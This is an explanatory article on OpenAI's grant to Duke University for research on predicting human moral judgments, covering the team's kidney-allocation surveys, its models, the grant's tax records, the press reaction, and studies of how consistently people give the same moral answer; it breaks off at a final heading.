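# OpenAI's grant to Duke University for predicting human moral judgments

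## The Duke team's earlier work on predicting moral judgments

OpenAI gave Duke University about $1 million for a project called "Making Moral AI", which began in 2022 and drew press attention only in November 2024. The project's stated goal was to develop algorithms that predict human moral judgments in medicine, law and business.

In this research, a moral judgment is a person's decision about what should be done in a particular case. In nearly every case, two patients need a kidney, only one kidney is available, and someone must choose who gets it. Three people at Duke had worked on that problem for years before OpenAI funded any of their work. *Machine Morality*, a Templeton World Charity Foundation podcast episode about them, introduces Walter Sinnott-Armstrong as an ethicist in the philosophy department, Jana Schaich Borg as a neuroscientist and Vincent Conitzer as a computer scientist.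 Conitzer has since moved to Carnegie Mellon and Oxford.

Conitzer was the primary investigator on an earlier $200,000 grant, *How to Build Ethics into Robust Artificial Intelligence*, from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funds work on AI risk. According to the proposal, most AI systems weigh only consequences, while people also care about rights, promises, motives and family roles. Schaich Borg directed *How to Use Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Human Moral Intelligence*, a $205,147 grant from the Templeton World Charity Foundation that ran from July 2018 to August 2020. In this more practical project, the team wanted to learn how ignorance, bias and fatigue distort moral judgments, and how to present advice so that decision-makers would listen to it. The foundation dates the team's work on kidney exchange to 2015. OpenAI's award was about two and a half times the two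 grants combined.

### From choices to weights

The team rejected two obvious ways to put morality into a computer. The first is to program the machine to apply a moral theory, but philosophers disagree about which theory is right, and even an innocent-sounding rule like "minimize harm" might lead the machine to recommend killing everyone, since the dead suffer no harm. The second is to have a learning system find patterns in thousands of moral stories. This takes a huge amount of data, and the system may predict that people will call an act wrong but not show why.

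The team's compromise is a form of preference elicitation, which means learning what people value by asking them to choose between options and fitting a model to their choices. The researchers first ask people which facts about a patient ought to matter and which ought not. They then invent patients who differ only in the features that people accepted, and ask people to choose between two at a time, a method called pairwise comparison. Software finds the weights for these features that make the recorded choices most probable, and the researchers use those weights to predict how a person would choose between a pair they have not yet seen. The researchers don't ask people for the weights directly because, as Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg explain in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, people seem better at naming the features that matter than at reporting how much each should count in a conflict.

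The usual formula for the last step is the Bradley-Terry model. Each patient gets a score *s*, the sum of their features multiplied by the weights, and the difference between two scores gives the probability of a choice:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

As an example with invented weights, suppose each year of life the transplant would bring counts for 0.1 and each dependent child counts for 0.5. Patient A would gain 10 more years than patient B, but B has two more children. A's advantage is 10 × 0.1 = 1 and B's is 2 × 0.5 = 1, so the difference is zero and the model predicts an even split. If A would instead gain 15 more years than B, the difference becomes 0.5 and the probability of choosing A rises to about 62%.

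Adding up weights like this is convenient but probably too simple. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, a philosopher at the University of Guelph, doubt that moral considerations work this way. For example, many people may see five dependent children as a reason to give a parent the kidney, but perhaps not if the parent has been convicted of child abuse, and a single fixed weight for "children" cannot capture that difference.

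### The kidney exchange study

Many kidney patients have a relative who is willing to donate but incompatible. A kidney exchange matches such pairs so that donors give to each other's patients. With many pairs, the best arrangement is too hard to find by hand, so exchanges in the United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands use algorithms. Committees set the priorities in those algorithms, often by ad hoc and opaque rules. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) tried taking the priorities from the public instead.

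The team began by asking 100 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to name four features that a kidney policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not. Workers named age 80 times as a feature that ought to count and 10 times as one that ought not. The corresponding counts were 53 and 5 for health habits such as diet and drug use, 44 and 9 for general health, and 18 and 5 for dependents, which ranked fourth. The team kept only the top three. The figure for age is probably too high, because the survey's instructions used age as their example.

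A second group of 289 workers then made the choices. Each feature had two possible values, which gives eight possible patients and 28 possible pairs, and every participant judged all 28. The 8,092 answers produced this ranking:

| Age | Alcohol before diagnosis | Other health | Share of comparisons won | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 drink a month | no major problem | 94% | 1.000 |
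| 30 | 1 drink a month | skin cancer in remission | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | no major problem | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | no major problem | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | skin cancer in remission | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | skin cancer in remission | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | no major problem | 24% | 0.011 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | skin cancer in remission | 6% | 0.003 |

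The scores in the last column are e raised to the power *s* in the formula above, so the chance that one patient beats another is the first patient's score divided by the sum of both scores. The healthy young light drinker beats the one with skin cancer with probability 1 / 1.236, or about 81%. Drinking counted for more than cancer. Age mattered a great deal, but a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank still ranked above a 30-year-old with both a drinking habit and a history of cancer.

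Freedman and colleagues used these scores only to break ties. Their algorithm first finds the largest number of patients that any arrangement can serve. Among the arrangements that serve that many, it then picks the one whose patients have the highest total score. It therefore never passes over two patients to save one with a better profile. The survey gave no basis for such a trade, because no respondent had to choose between saving more patients and saving fewer.

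The team tested the algorithm on a simulated exchange, in 20 runs of five years each. About 62% of pairs found a match whether or not the algorithm used the scores to break ties. When it did, the most favored patients got a match nearly twice as often as the least favored, whereas a patient's profile otherwise made no difference to the odds. Almost all of the change fell on pairs who are hard to match anyway, because the patient has type O blood or the donor has type AB.

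Such scores don't need to be very precise to break ties. When the researchers replaced the fitted scores with evenly spaced ones, running from 1 down to 0.993 in the same order, the simulation matched each kind of patient about as often as before. The results depended mainly on the order of the scores. This makes such a system easier to build, but it also makes the simulation a weak test of whether the fitted numbers are right.

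Freedman and colleagues offered this work as a proof of concept and advised against using their weights in a real exchange. They cautioned that Mechanical Turk workers may not represent the public, that two values for age are too few, and that doctors, patients and donors would need a say. They also noted that a model can match only some moral judgments, because people disagree with one another and with themselves. The team later measured how often people contradict themselves.

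### When people would rather not choose

Participants in the kidney exchange survey had to answer every question. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) studied what happens when people can decline to choose. They showed 15 pairs of patients to two groups. The first group, of 60 people, had to pick a patient, while the second, of 62, could also choose to flip a coin.

The second group flipped the coin in 275 of 930 answers. Neither discarding these flips nor counting each as half a vote for either patient reproduced the forced group's results. In the forced group, the more popular patient of each pair took 83% of the votes. In the coin-flip group, that share was 89% after discarding the flips and 77% after splitting them, and both differences from the forced group were statistically significant. If people were indecisive only when the options were about equally good,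 as is commonly assumed, either method should have matched the forced group. On one question, 54 people in the forced group chose one patient and 6 chose the other, while in the coin-flip group 35 people flipped and only 22 chose the favorite.

In an example from McElfresh and colleagues, two patients differ only in that one has three drinks a week and the other four. People who must choose between them overwhelmingly favor the lighter drinker, but most would rather flip a coin. A model trained only on the forced choices would learn a consistent preference against the heavier drinker, even though most people think the difference is too small to matter.

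For a second experiment, the team expressed several possible reasons for flipping as formulas, each with a threshold. A person might flip when the two patients' scores are close, when they are far apart, when both patients look like poor candidates, when both look like good ones, or whenever neither patient is better on every feature. For each participant, the team fitted each formula to 20 of the person's 40 answers and tested it on the other 20. They also fitted a standard logit model (the Bradley-Terry approach) and a small neural network for comparison.

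No model predicted best for a majority of people in either group. Among the 106 people who used the coin at least once, the neural network predicted best for 30, the "scores are close" model for 29, the "both are good candidates" model for 22 and the standard model for only 5. In a separate group of 132 people who had no coin, the neural network predicted best for 61. The "scores are far apart" model came second, with 31, which surprised the researchers because they had included it mainly for completeness.

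The margins were small. The models can be compared by the average probability (strictly, a geometric mean) they gave to the answer the person went on to choose. With two possible answers, blind guessing gives 50%. For the median person in the forced-choice group, the standard model gave about 58% and the best of the new ones about 63%. With the coin as a third answer, guessing gives 33%, the standard model gave 41% and the "both are good candidates" model gave 44%. In that group, the neural network gave 96% to the 20 answers it had trained on but only 32% to new ones, so at least for the typical participant it had memorized those answers and learned little from them. The simpler models predicted better, and it was also possible to see what they had learned, which was that most people favored younger patients, lighter drinkers and those with more dependents.

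### Advice and its influence

Even an accurate prediction might change a person's mind if they saw it. Chan, Doyle and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* with a fictitious AI. They gave participants a randomly chosen assessment, supposedly from the AI, which said that they cared more about patients' life expectancy or more about patients' dependents. It had no effect when participants received it after making ten choices. In a second experiment, they received it before choosing. Those told that they valued life expectancy chose the longer-lived patient 56% of the time, against 45% in a group that got no assessment, a difference just short of the usual threshold for significance. Telling people that they cared about dependents had no clear effect. In a third experiment, the clearest shift, 60% against 40%, came when the researchers attributed the life expectancy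 assessment to "expert psychologists" instead of an AI.

That effect is modest, but awkward for the AI adviser the team wanted to build, which would help people make better moral judgments while leaving the decision to them. Schaich Borg calls the adviser a "moral GPS" in *A vision for the co-evolution of human and artificial moral intelligence*, a slide presentation that lists OpenAI among the funders. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg had made the same comparison earlier, noting that drivers follow a GPS against their own instincts because they know they can get lost. Their example is a transplant surgeon who gets a call at 3 a.m. and has a few minutes to decide which patient will receive a kidney. An adviser trained on hundreds of the surgeon's earlier judgments would predict what the surgeon would say when properly informed and thinking clearly. If the prediction matches the surgeon's judgment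 that night, the surgeon can be more confident. If it doesn't, the surgeon has a reason to stop and think, or to call the ethics committee if there is time.

In interviews for the Templeton World Charity Foundation, Sinnott-Armstrong described a similar use for committees. A committee with an hour for ten cases could spend all of it on the two where it disagrees with the computer. If the members still think the computer is wrong, they can enter their decision for the model to learn from.

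The system would primarily learn the user's own judgments. Schaich Borg told the foundation that one version would tell people when a choice does not fit their past choices or the principles they say they hold. But a person can be consistently prejudiced, so another version would compare the user with their local community, their profession or the population at large. Sinnott-Armstrong was content for communities to differ, with North Carolina counting a criminal record against a patient while California does not, and each learning from the other's experience.

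The adviser is supposed to improve on its users' judgments, not just copy them, which is harder. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want to correct for errors caused by ignorance, confusion and partiality. For ignorance, they would give people more or less information about the same case and measure how their answers change. For confusion, they would describe patients with three, six or nine features and look for weights that appear only when the description gets long. For partiality, they would leave out features that people reject, such as race, then check whether the model still treats otherwise similar black and white patients differently, and adjust it if so. In the Templeton interviews, Sinnott-Armstrong went further and said that a computer cannot be biased if nobody enters the patient's race. In their paper, he and Skorburg are more careful, and write that a postal code can stand in for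 race and that some bias may survive every correction.

They had not tried all of these corrections, and some would be hard to check. A researcher can check a plain prediction against the person's next answer, but checking a prediction of what the person would say if better informed and less confused requires putting the person in those conditions and asking. Even plain prediction was difficult. At a computer science conference, the team fitted a model to each visitor's choices and tried to predict new ones, and Sinnott-Armstrong reported that it "worked better than chance but not as well as we would have hoped."

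The three researchers covered AI ethics more broadly, including safety, privacy and fairness, in *Moral AI: And How We Get There*, which Penguin published in 2024 while OpenAI's grant was running. In Schaich Borg's slides, users would do more of the work. They would build and correct their own model when they are calm and have time to think, and might find out what they believe in the process. This partly answers a worry she had raised in the Templeton interviews, that people who rely on such an adviser could stop practicing moral judgment themselves. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg consider that danger overblown.

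## The award of 2022, its disclosure in November 2024 and the reactions

On November 22, 2024, the technology news site TechCrunch reported that OpenAI had listed a grant to Duke for "Research AI Morality" in its nonprofit's tax filing. OpenAI described the grant as part of a three-year, $1 million award due to end in 2025.

### The sum, the payer and the dates

The start date comes from *Making Moral AI*, an entry in Duke University's online list of grants. The entry lists OpenAI LP as the funder and a term of July 1, 2022 to June 30, 2026, but does not state the amount.

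The sums come from the tax returns of OpenAI Inc., the nonprofit. Tax-exempt organizations in the United States file such a return each year, and the public can read it. The one that TechCrunch found, OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023, has a signature date of November 13, 2024, nine days before the story. The returns for the years before and after it fill in more of the record:

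| Year | Paid to Duke | Stated purpose | All grants by the nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $333,333 | Research Support | $363,333 |
| 2023 | $333,333 | Research AI Morality | $2,641,712 |
| 2024 | none | | $7,610,333 |

OpenAI had already reported the grant to Duke in its 2022 tax return, where it gave the purpose only as "Research Support". The grant made up 92% of what the nonprofit gave away that year.

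The returns confirm $666,666 of the reported $1 million. Each payment is a third of $1 million, as one would expect if OpenAI paid a three-year award in yearly installments. The returns show no third payment. OpenAI listed no grant to Duke for 2024, and the grants it did list add up exactly to that year's total. The nonprofit could not have paid the money in 2021 either, because it gave away only $75,000 that year. It may have paid the rest after 2024, or another OpenAI company may have paid it.

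They also conflict with Duke's record of who the funder was. OpenAI Inc., founded in 2015 and renamed the OpenAI Foundation in October 2025, is a charity. OpenAI LP was a "capped-profit" company, which limited how much investors and employees could earn. The charity controlled it and used it to raise money and hire staff. The 2023 return no longer lists OpenAI LP among the related companies and instead lists others, such as OpenAI Global LLC.

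Duke names the company, OpenAI LP, as the funder, but its parent charity made both of the payments on record. OpenAI LP may have signed the agreement and left the payments to the charity, or Duke may have entered the wrong OpenAI entity in its database. The records don't show which explanation is right. This matters somewhat because a charity has to spend its money on charitable purposes, while a company can sponsor research for the sake of its products.

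The end dates differ too. Three years from July 2022 would end in June 2025, which fits the press reports, but Duke's end date is a year later. The grant may have been extended, as universities often do so that researchers can finish the work, and a late third payment would fit that explanation. Neither Duke's entry nor the tax returns mention an extension.

### What the press got wrong

Duke had announced the grant in a press release, which eWeek quotes. There, Duke limited the project's goal to predicting judgments in cases where morally relevant features conflict, such as when one patient is younger and the other has more dependents. This stated aim continued the team's earlier work and was narrower than much of the coverage suggested.

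Some outlets treated the award as new. AI News' *OpenAI funds $1 million study on AI and morality at Duke University*, published on December 23, 2024, reported that OpenAI "is awarding" the money. By then the project was almost two and a half years old and OpenAI had paid at least two-thirds of the sum.

The German technology site heise made a different mistake in *Predicting moral decisions*, reporting that the grant pays for a professorship in moral AI. Nothing in Duke's records supports this. Duke's faculty page *Walter Sinnott-Armstrong* lists "Making Moral AI" as a research grant with the philosopher as principal investigator, and his chair is the Chauncey Stillman professorship of practical ethics. The error may have come from a phrase like "to Duke professors", which The Economic Times used to describe the grant in *OpenAI's funding into AI morality research* (2024).

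A more important mistake was to confuse predicting moral judgments with making them. Crowley (2024) told newsletter readers in *OpenAI funds AI with morals?* that the project would develop AI that can make moral judgments. A model might correctly predict that most people would give a kidney to the younger patient, but this doesn't show that they would be right, and someone still has to decide who gets it.

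### How secret the project was

Sinnott-Armstrong told TechCrunch that he could not talk about the work. Other outlets reported this differently. Heise wrote that he was "not allowed" to talk, which implies that someone had forbidden it, while ForkLog's *OpenAI Backs Research into AI Morality* reported that he declined to comment on the work's progress. Neither gave a reason. OpenAI stated in its return for 2024 that, depending on the grant, it may require a written agreement and regular reports from those it funds. It did not mention confidentiality, and Duke was not among that year's recipients.

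Schaich Borg was more open than Sinnott-Armstrong. Her slides for the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, begin by listing OpenAI, the Templeton World Charity Foundation and two programs at Duke as funders. The slides are undated, but they mention the team's "recent book", so they probably date from 2024 or later. Several of the team's published papers also acknowledge support from OpenAI.

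Schaich Borg also writes in the slides that the team has been applying its approach to kidney allocation and is extending it to other scarce medical resources and to job applications and promotions. These uses cover medicine and business but not law, the third field in the stated aim.

OpenAI has described the project only briefly. In its returns for 2022 and 2023, it named Duke among its partners in AI research and studies of AI's impact. Neither those returns nor the articles by heise, eWeek and AI News mention a plan to use the results in ChatGPT or any other product. Separately from this award, OpenAI is a partner in a program on using AI to speed up scientific discovery, for which Deep Tech at Duke selected four projects.

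The coverage contains little from ethicists outside the team. The articles by heise, eWeek and AI News quote none on the grant. Heise does quote the philosopher Ruth Chang on AI in general, saying that if we can't get AI to respect human values, we should accept that it can be of limited use to us. The objections to the project itself came mainly from journalists.

### The objections

TechCrunch's objections were mostly about language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text. The team's earlier models were much smaller and learned only from survey answers, so some of the objections only partly apply to them.

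TechCrunch's main example was Delphi, a language model that the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI released in 2021. Delphi had learned from people's judgments about everyday situations, and users could ask it moral questions in their own words. TechCrunch pointed out that rewording a question could change Delphi's verdict. Schaich Borg's slides cite Delphi more favorably, as a system whose answers human raters found acceptable 92% of the time. Both can be true because the 92% is an average over questions with a given wording, and a system can do well on those questions but still contradict itself when they are reworded.

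The Duke models can't fail in quite this way, because they don't take sentences as input. The same facts about a patient always produce the same score. But the coin-flip experiment showed that the people who supplied the choices answered differently depending on how the researchers asked. Wording would affect the models' scores too if users could describe cases in their own words, because a program would then have to turn each description into features.

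The trade-off for this stability is a narrower scope. A model of kidney choices can only compare kidney patients, and only on the features in the survey, while Delphi would take a question about almost anything.

TechCrunch also objected that training data favors Western values. Language models learn largely from the web, where Western views are overrepresented, and they may repeat those views as if everyone shared them. The Duke models use no text from the web, so any bias of this kind must come from the people who took the survey and the researchers who designed it. The team had warned that its participants might not represent the public.

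If the weights reflect the views of only one country, that is a weakness, but researchers can find and correct it by repeating the survey in another country, fitting new weights to the answers and comparing the two sets. The list of features is harder to fix. If people elsewhere care about something that the team's first survey group rarely mentioned, new weights won't help, because the later survey never asks about it. According to heise, the Duke researchers are also studying moral differences in how China and the United States use AI.

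Another objection, which the team accepts, is that philosophers have argued about ethics for centuries without agreeing on a theory. Conitzer (2024), in *Why should we ever automate moral decision making?*, points out that computer scientists can rely on accepted mathematics in other areas, such as logic for proving theorems, probability for weighing uncertain evidence and game theory for playing poker. Moral reasoning has no comparable framework, and simple theories lead to badly wrong conclusions. For example, a crude utilitarian rule that the right act is whatever does the most good overall might require doctors to kill a patient with a minor illness and give the organs to several people who would otherwise die.

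Conitzer doesn't expect an accepted framework soon. He also doubts that AI could work out ethics by itself, because its training environments are too simple and nobody is sure how to do such training. He argues that the most promising approach for now is for AI to learn from human moral decisions, using either carefully collected judgments in one area or very broad data. The paper grew out of a talk he gave in August 2023 and does not mention OpenAI's grant.

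This is a good reply for prediction, because the researchers can check whether a model correctly predicts a surgeon's next choice without a moral theory. The reply is weaker when a hospital needs one policy and its doctors disagree. Freedman and colleagues counted every participant's answers equally, but giving more weight to doctors or to patients might have produced a different ranking. Choosing between these methods is a moral question, and more data about what people think won't settle it. Developers of language models also have to decide whose judgments count.

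TechCrunch's last objection was that a statistical model does not understand ethics. AI News and eWeek similarly argued that such systems find patterns but miss the emotional and cultural side of morality. A model can still predict moral judgments well without understanding them. For example, it may correctly predict that a surgeon will favor a parent without understanding why dependents matter.

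A single fixed weight for children cannot handle unusual cases, such as a parent convicted of child abuse. A language model would probably do better because it has learned from a great deal of writing about families and abuse, so this objection is stronger against the small models than against the large ones. But anyone who reads a small model's list of features and weights can see that it contains nothing about abuse, and can add it. Users can correct a model only if they understand it, which is one reason Schaich Borg commits the team in her slides to interpretable methods over "black box models".

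AI News also raised concerns about misuse in defense and surveillance, but gave no evidence that OpenAI or Duke intends this. Weights for age and drinking habits would be of no use to an army, but anyone could use the same method to survey soldiers or police officers about hard cases and fit a model to their answers.

### Whether to automate moral decisions at all

AI News also asked whether ethical decisions should stay with humans. Conitzer lists seven reasons why people may hand some of them to AI anyway. He does not argue that the benefits outweigh the dangers in any particular case, and he wants the list to be useful even to opponents. For each reason he considers what could go wrong, which depends largely on whether people can still check the decisions:

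| Reason | Conitzer's example | Can people check the decisions? |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | A self-driving car has to brake or swerve around an accident | No, so there is no clear limit to the harm |
| Scale | Whether to show a sensitive ad, decided for millions of users | Yes, by reviewing samples |
| Complex optimization | Matching donors and patients in a kidney exchange | Yes, by comparing the AI's plan with a human one |
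| Better knowledge of consequences | Proposing a new drug or an unusual treatment | Often not, if people can't follow the AI's reasons |
| Transparency | A fixed system for allocating organs, which nobody can bribe | Yes, but overruling it undoes much of the benefit |
| Poor human judgment | Holding back an email that a drunk user wants to send at night | Sometimes, if another person can look at it quickly |
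| Cost | Choosing which callers to a health hotline get to speak to a person | Yes, by reviewing samples |

The kidney exchange is the example closest to the team's own work. Conitzer argues that the moral choice can't be left entirely to a committee, because the computer needs some standard of what makes a plan good before it can pick a few to propose. The committee can't look through all the possible plans itself, because their number grows exponentially with the number of patients. Even the usual goal of arranging as many transplants as possible is a moral choice, and Conitzer is not sure it is the right one.

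This somewhat conflicts with the idea of a moral GPS, an adviser that would leave every decision to its user. A surgeon can check a prediction about two patients, but a large exchange has too many possible plans for anyone to check them all, and Conitzer warns that it is naive to think people can always step in. Where a fixed system protects against bias and bribery, he suggests a compromise in which only a supermajority of human judges could overrule it.

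## Whether people give the same moral answer twice: surveys of 2024 and 2025

At least five papers by the Duke team thank OpenAI for financial support:

- Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (July 2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, simulated a method that chooses each question in light of a person's earlier answers.
- Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (August 2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people the same questions again and again over two weeks.
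- *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (March 2025) reports on interviews about how people decide.
- Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (September 2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, built a two-stage model, which simplifies each feature before combining them.
- Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (November 2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger survey on how people's answers change.

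All five papers are about kidney allocation, although the first uses it only as the main example for its simulations. None is about law or business. Cousins and colleagues mention criminal sentencing, but only as a field where their kind of model would be desirable.

The acknowledgements don't name a particular grant, so the link between these papers and "Making Moral AI" is inferred from their authors and dates. The inference is fairly safe because all five papers appeared during the grant's term and include Sinnott-Armstrong and Schaich Borg as authors. In the three papers from 2025, the thanks to OpenAI also come only from authors who were at Duke during the project, not from the two at Carnegie Mellon, Conitzer and Hoda Heidari.

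### The 2024 stability study

Researchers who model moral judgments usually survey each person only once, as the team had done in its kidney exchange study. If people would answer differently the next day, a model fitted to one day's answers may misrepresent them.

To measure how often this happens, Boerstler and colleagues recruited 30 people for a first study and 82 for a second through Prolific, an online service for finding survey participants. They asked each person to complete ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 pairs of kidney patients in each session. Many people dropped out, so the team analyzed only those who gave at least 300 of the 600 answers, which left 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second.

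The first study described patients by the decades of life they would gain, their child dependents, their drinking and their past serious crimes. The second used years of life gained, elderly dependents, years on the waiting list, expected working hours after the transplant and obesity. Most pairs of patients were random, but six pairs appeared in every session, once per session in the first study and twice in the second. The researchers chose three of the six to be easy and three to divide people. They swapped the patients' positions and shuffled the features to make the repeats harder to notice.

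Response stability is how often a person gives their most frequent answer to a repeated case. Someone who picks the same patient 8 times out of 10 has a response stability of 80%. The lowest possible score is 50%, but a person who answered at random 20 times would score about 59% on average, because the measure counts whichever answer is more common.

In both studies, response stability was about 99% on the easy cases, where almost all participants agreed. It was 86% to 88% on the second study's three contested cases. Stability was higher on the first study's hard cases, at 90% to 95%, but only one of those cases divided people as much as the researchers had intended.

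In one contested case, patient A would gain 10 years of life, has one elderly dependent and has waited five years. Patient B would gain 20 years and could work twice as many hours, but has no dependents and has waited three years. A is underweight and B is obese. Participants chose A 53% of the time, and the average response stability was 86%. If a person with that score judges the case twice and the answers are independent, they will differ about 24% of the time. A model that always predicts the person's usual answer to this case will be right 86% of the time, and no model given only the patients' features can do better.

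On the contested cases, individual scores ranged from 50% to 100%, and only 5 of the 52 participants gave the same answer every time a case was repeated. Boerstler and colleagues note that earlier research found similar instability in dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others, where 8% to 20% of participants changed their judgment.

### Why close calls are unsteady but informative

Carelessness does not seem to be the main cause. In the second study, participants had to confirm each choice in a pop-up window, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. They also took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. In the case above, those answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 for the usual ones. The number of differences between patients did not explain much either, since in one of the easy cases the patients differed on all five features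 and response stability was still 99%.

The best explanation was that people change their answer when a case is a close call for them. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each person's choices and compared the two patients' scores. On the contested cases, people with a larger gap between the scores answered more consistently (a rank correlation of 0.54). This evidence is partly circular, because the answers to the repeated cases helped determine the scores, and switching brings the two scores closer together. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues avoided this problem in 2025 by fitting the scores only to cases that were not repeated, and found the same pattern.

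A single answer is least reliable on close calls, near the point where a person would switch from one patient to the other. Unfortunately, these are also the questions from which researchers learn the most. For example, they may want to know how many extra years of life a person considers as important as one dependent child. If patient A would gain 20 more years than B and also has more children, almost everyone will choose A, so researchers learn little about how the person weighs the two factors. If A would gain five more years but B has one more child, they learn whether the child counts for more or less than five years.

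Switching isn't always a mistake. A person who finds two patients equally deserving may pick either one, much as participants in the team's indecision experiment chose to flip a coin, so their answers may vary even though their views haven't changed. But as Boerstler and colleagues point out, the patients are not indifferent to the choice, so a model should be able to recognize when a person has no preference.

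### Comparing models from different days

The repeated cases covered only six pairs of patients. To use the rest of the answers, the team fitted a separate model to each person's answers from each session and measured how often that person's models made the same prediction, called model stability. The models were random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. In the second study, the team compared the models' predictions on all 5.76 million possible pairs of patients.

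Two comparisons put the results in context. One was between models of different people, and the other used an artificial participant who always followed the same rule. In the second study, this participant gave the kidney to whoever had waited longer, breaking ties by elderly dependents, then by years of life gained, and so on.

| Average share of identical predictions | First study | Second study |
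|---|---|---|
| Models of one person's different sessions | 80.9% | 79.6% |
| Models of different people | 75.2% | 73.4% |
| Models of a perfectly consistent rule | 88.3% | 88.6% |

Even the artificial participant, which followed a consistent rule, did not score 100%, because 60 answers are too few to learn the rule exactly. Real people scored about 9 points lower in the second study, which Boerstler and colleagues take as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next. The gap doesn't quite show this, because a real person with fixed weights might waver on close calls, which the artificial participant never did, and that alone would make the models differ.

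The researchers were also surprised that people agreed with themselves only about 6 points more than they agreed with others. This comparison is also uneven, because each model of a whole person used all of that person's sessions, up to 600 answers, while each single-session model used about 60. The smaller samples lower people's measured agreement with themselves, so the true difference is probably larger.

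Boerstler and colleagues allow that 80% to 90% stability may be good enough for choosing between a candy bar and a piece of fruit, and that a single session may be enough when people have clear preferences. But they argue that a survey should not guide policy on who gets a kidney unless it checked whether people's answers change. The team's own 2020 kidney exchange survey did not check this.

### Choosing the next question from earlier answers

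Answering hundreds of questions is tiring, and a busy surgeon may not agree to it. Active learning can reduce the number by using a person's earlier answers to choose the next question, much as someone guessing a number between 1 and 100 first asks whether it is above 50 and then halves the remaining range.

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues compared two versions of active learning against choosing questions at random. In active learning, the software updates its model of the person after each answer and then picks another pair of patients. One version picks the pair for which the model's prediction is least certain. The other, which is Bayesian, tracks the probability of many possible sets of preferences and picks the pair whose answer should reduce the uncertainty most.

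Both versions work well if the person's preferences stay the same, the model is of the right kind and the answers contain little noise. To test what happens when these conditions don't hold, the researchers simulated people who answered up to 50 questions. Most of them used fixed weights. The researchers scored each method on how well its model predicted 1,000 new choices.

In the first set of simulations, the simulated people changed their preferences partway through. Some kept only their most important feature, some went from using one feature to using all of them, and some switched to entirely new weights. With five features, the Bayesian version usually recovered. For example, when people narrowed down to their most important feature after 10 questions, it overtook random questions within another 10. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both versions often did no better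 than random questions, and sometimes did worse, because they had chosen questions to suit preferences the person no longer had and the old answers were still in the data.

Active learning also lost much of its advantage when the model did not match how the simulated people made decisions. The researchers simulated people who used if-then rules, people who gave dependents more weight when the patient was young, and people who considered facts that the survey left out. Active learning helped less as the mismatch grew.

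The effect of noise depended on where it came from. If people had fixed weights but made random errors when comparing the two scores, the Bayesian version still did better than random questions, even with a lot of noise. The version that always asks the hardest question lost its advantage as the noise grew, which is expected because random errors matter most when the scores are close. If the weights themselves varied from one question to the next, neither version had a clear advantage, except perhaps when the variation was very small.

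Researchers can adapt the method, for example by giving less weight to early answers or by letting features interact, but to choose the right fix they first need to know which problem they face. The simulations show how active learning can go wrong, but only a study with real participants could measure how often that happens.

### Moral change or noise

The 2025 survey was much larger. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people to complete five sessions of 60 cases, about two days apart on average. Each patient had eight features, including the chance that the body would reject the kidney. Six cases appeared twice in every session. In two of them, seven features favored one patient and one favored the other. In another two, two features favored each patient, and in the last two, four favored each.

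Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions, and 132 completed all five. People who keep coming back may be more careful than those who drop out, so the general public could be less consistent than these results suggest. The participants were laypeople judging imaginary patients, and doctors might answer differently. About 74% of the overall pool were white and 61% were women. The study by Boerstler and colleagues had similar limits and far fewer participants, most of them in the United States.

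Participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case. They were most consistent on the two cases with seven features on one side. Apart from close calls, participants were less consistent if they took more features into account, and somewhat less consistent if they took longer to answer.

For model stability, the team used a stricter measure than in 2024, because two models can make the same prediction by luck:

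model stability = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A score of 1 means the models always make the same prediction, and 0 means they agree no more often than chance. If chance agreement is 50%, the 79.6% from the 2024 study becomes about 0.59. In the new survey, models from sessions further apart in time agreed less, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

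The team then divided participants at the median of each measure, which gave four groups:

| Answers to repeated cases | Models from different sessions | People | How their decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Used few features and relied more and more on the most important one |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Simplified in the same way, but started with more features |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features throughout, with little change |
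| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used the most features and kept changing their importance |

These labels are relative. Splitting a group at the median puts about half of the people on the "unstable" side however consistent everyone is.

People in the last group were the hardest to predict. When the team trained a small neural network on each person's answers, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for this group than for the first. The gap was 5 points for GPT-2, an old, small language model that the team trained on everyone's answers together, but GPT-2 made more errors than the individual networks in every group.

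Predictions for the last group also got worse with time when the team trained models on one session and tested them on later ones. The rise in errors was statistically significant for models trained on the first, third or fourth session, and just short of significant for those trained on the second. For models trained on the first session, the estimated rise was a few percentage points. Random noise alone would make people hard to predict but would not make predictions steadily worse, so at least some of these people probably changed how they decided.

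### Which answer to follow

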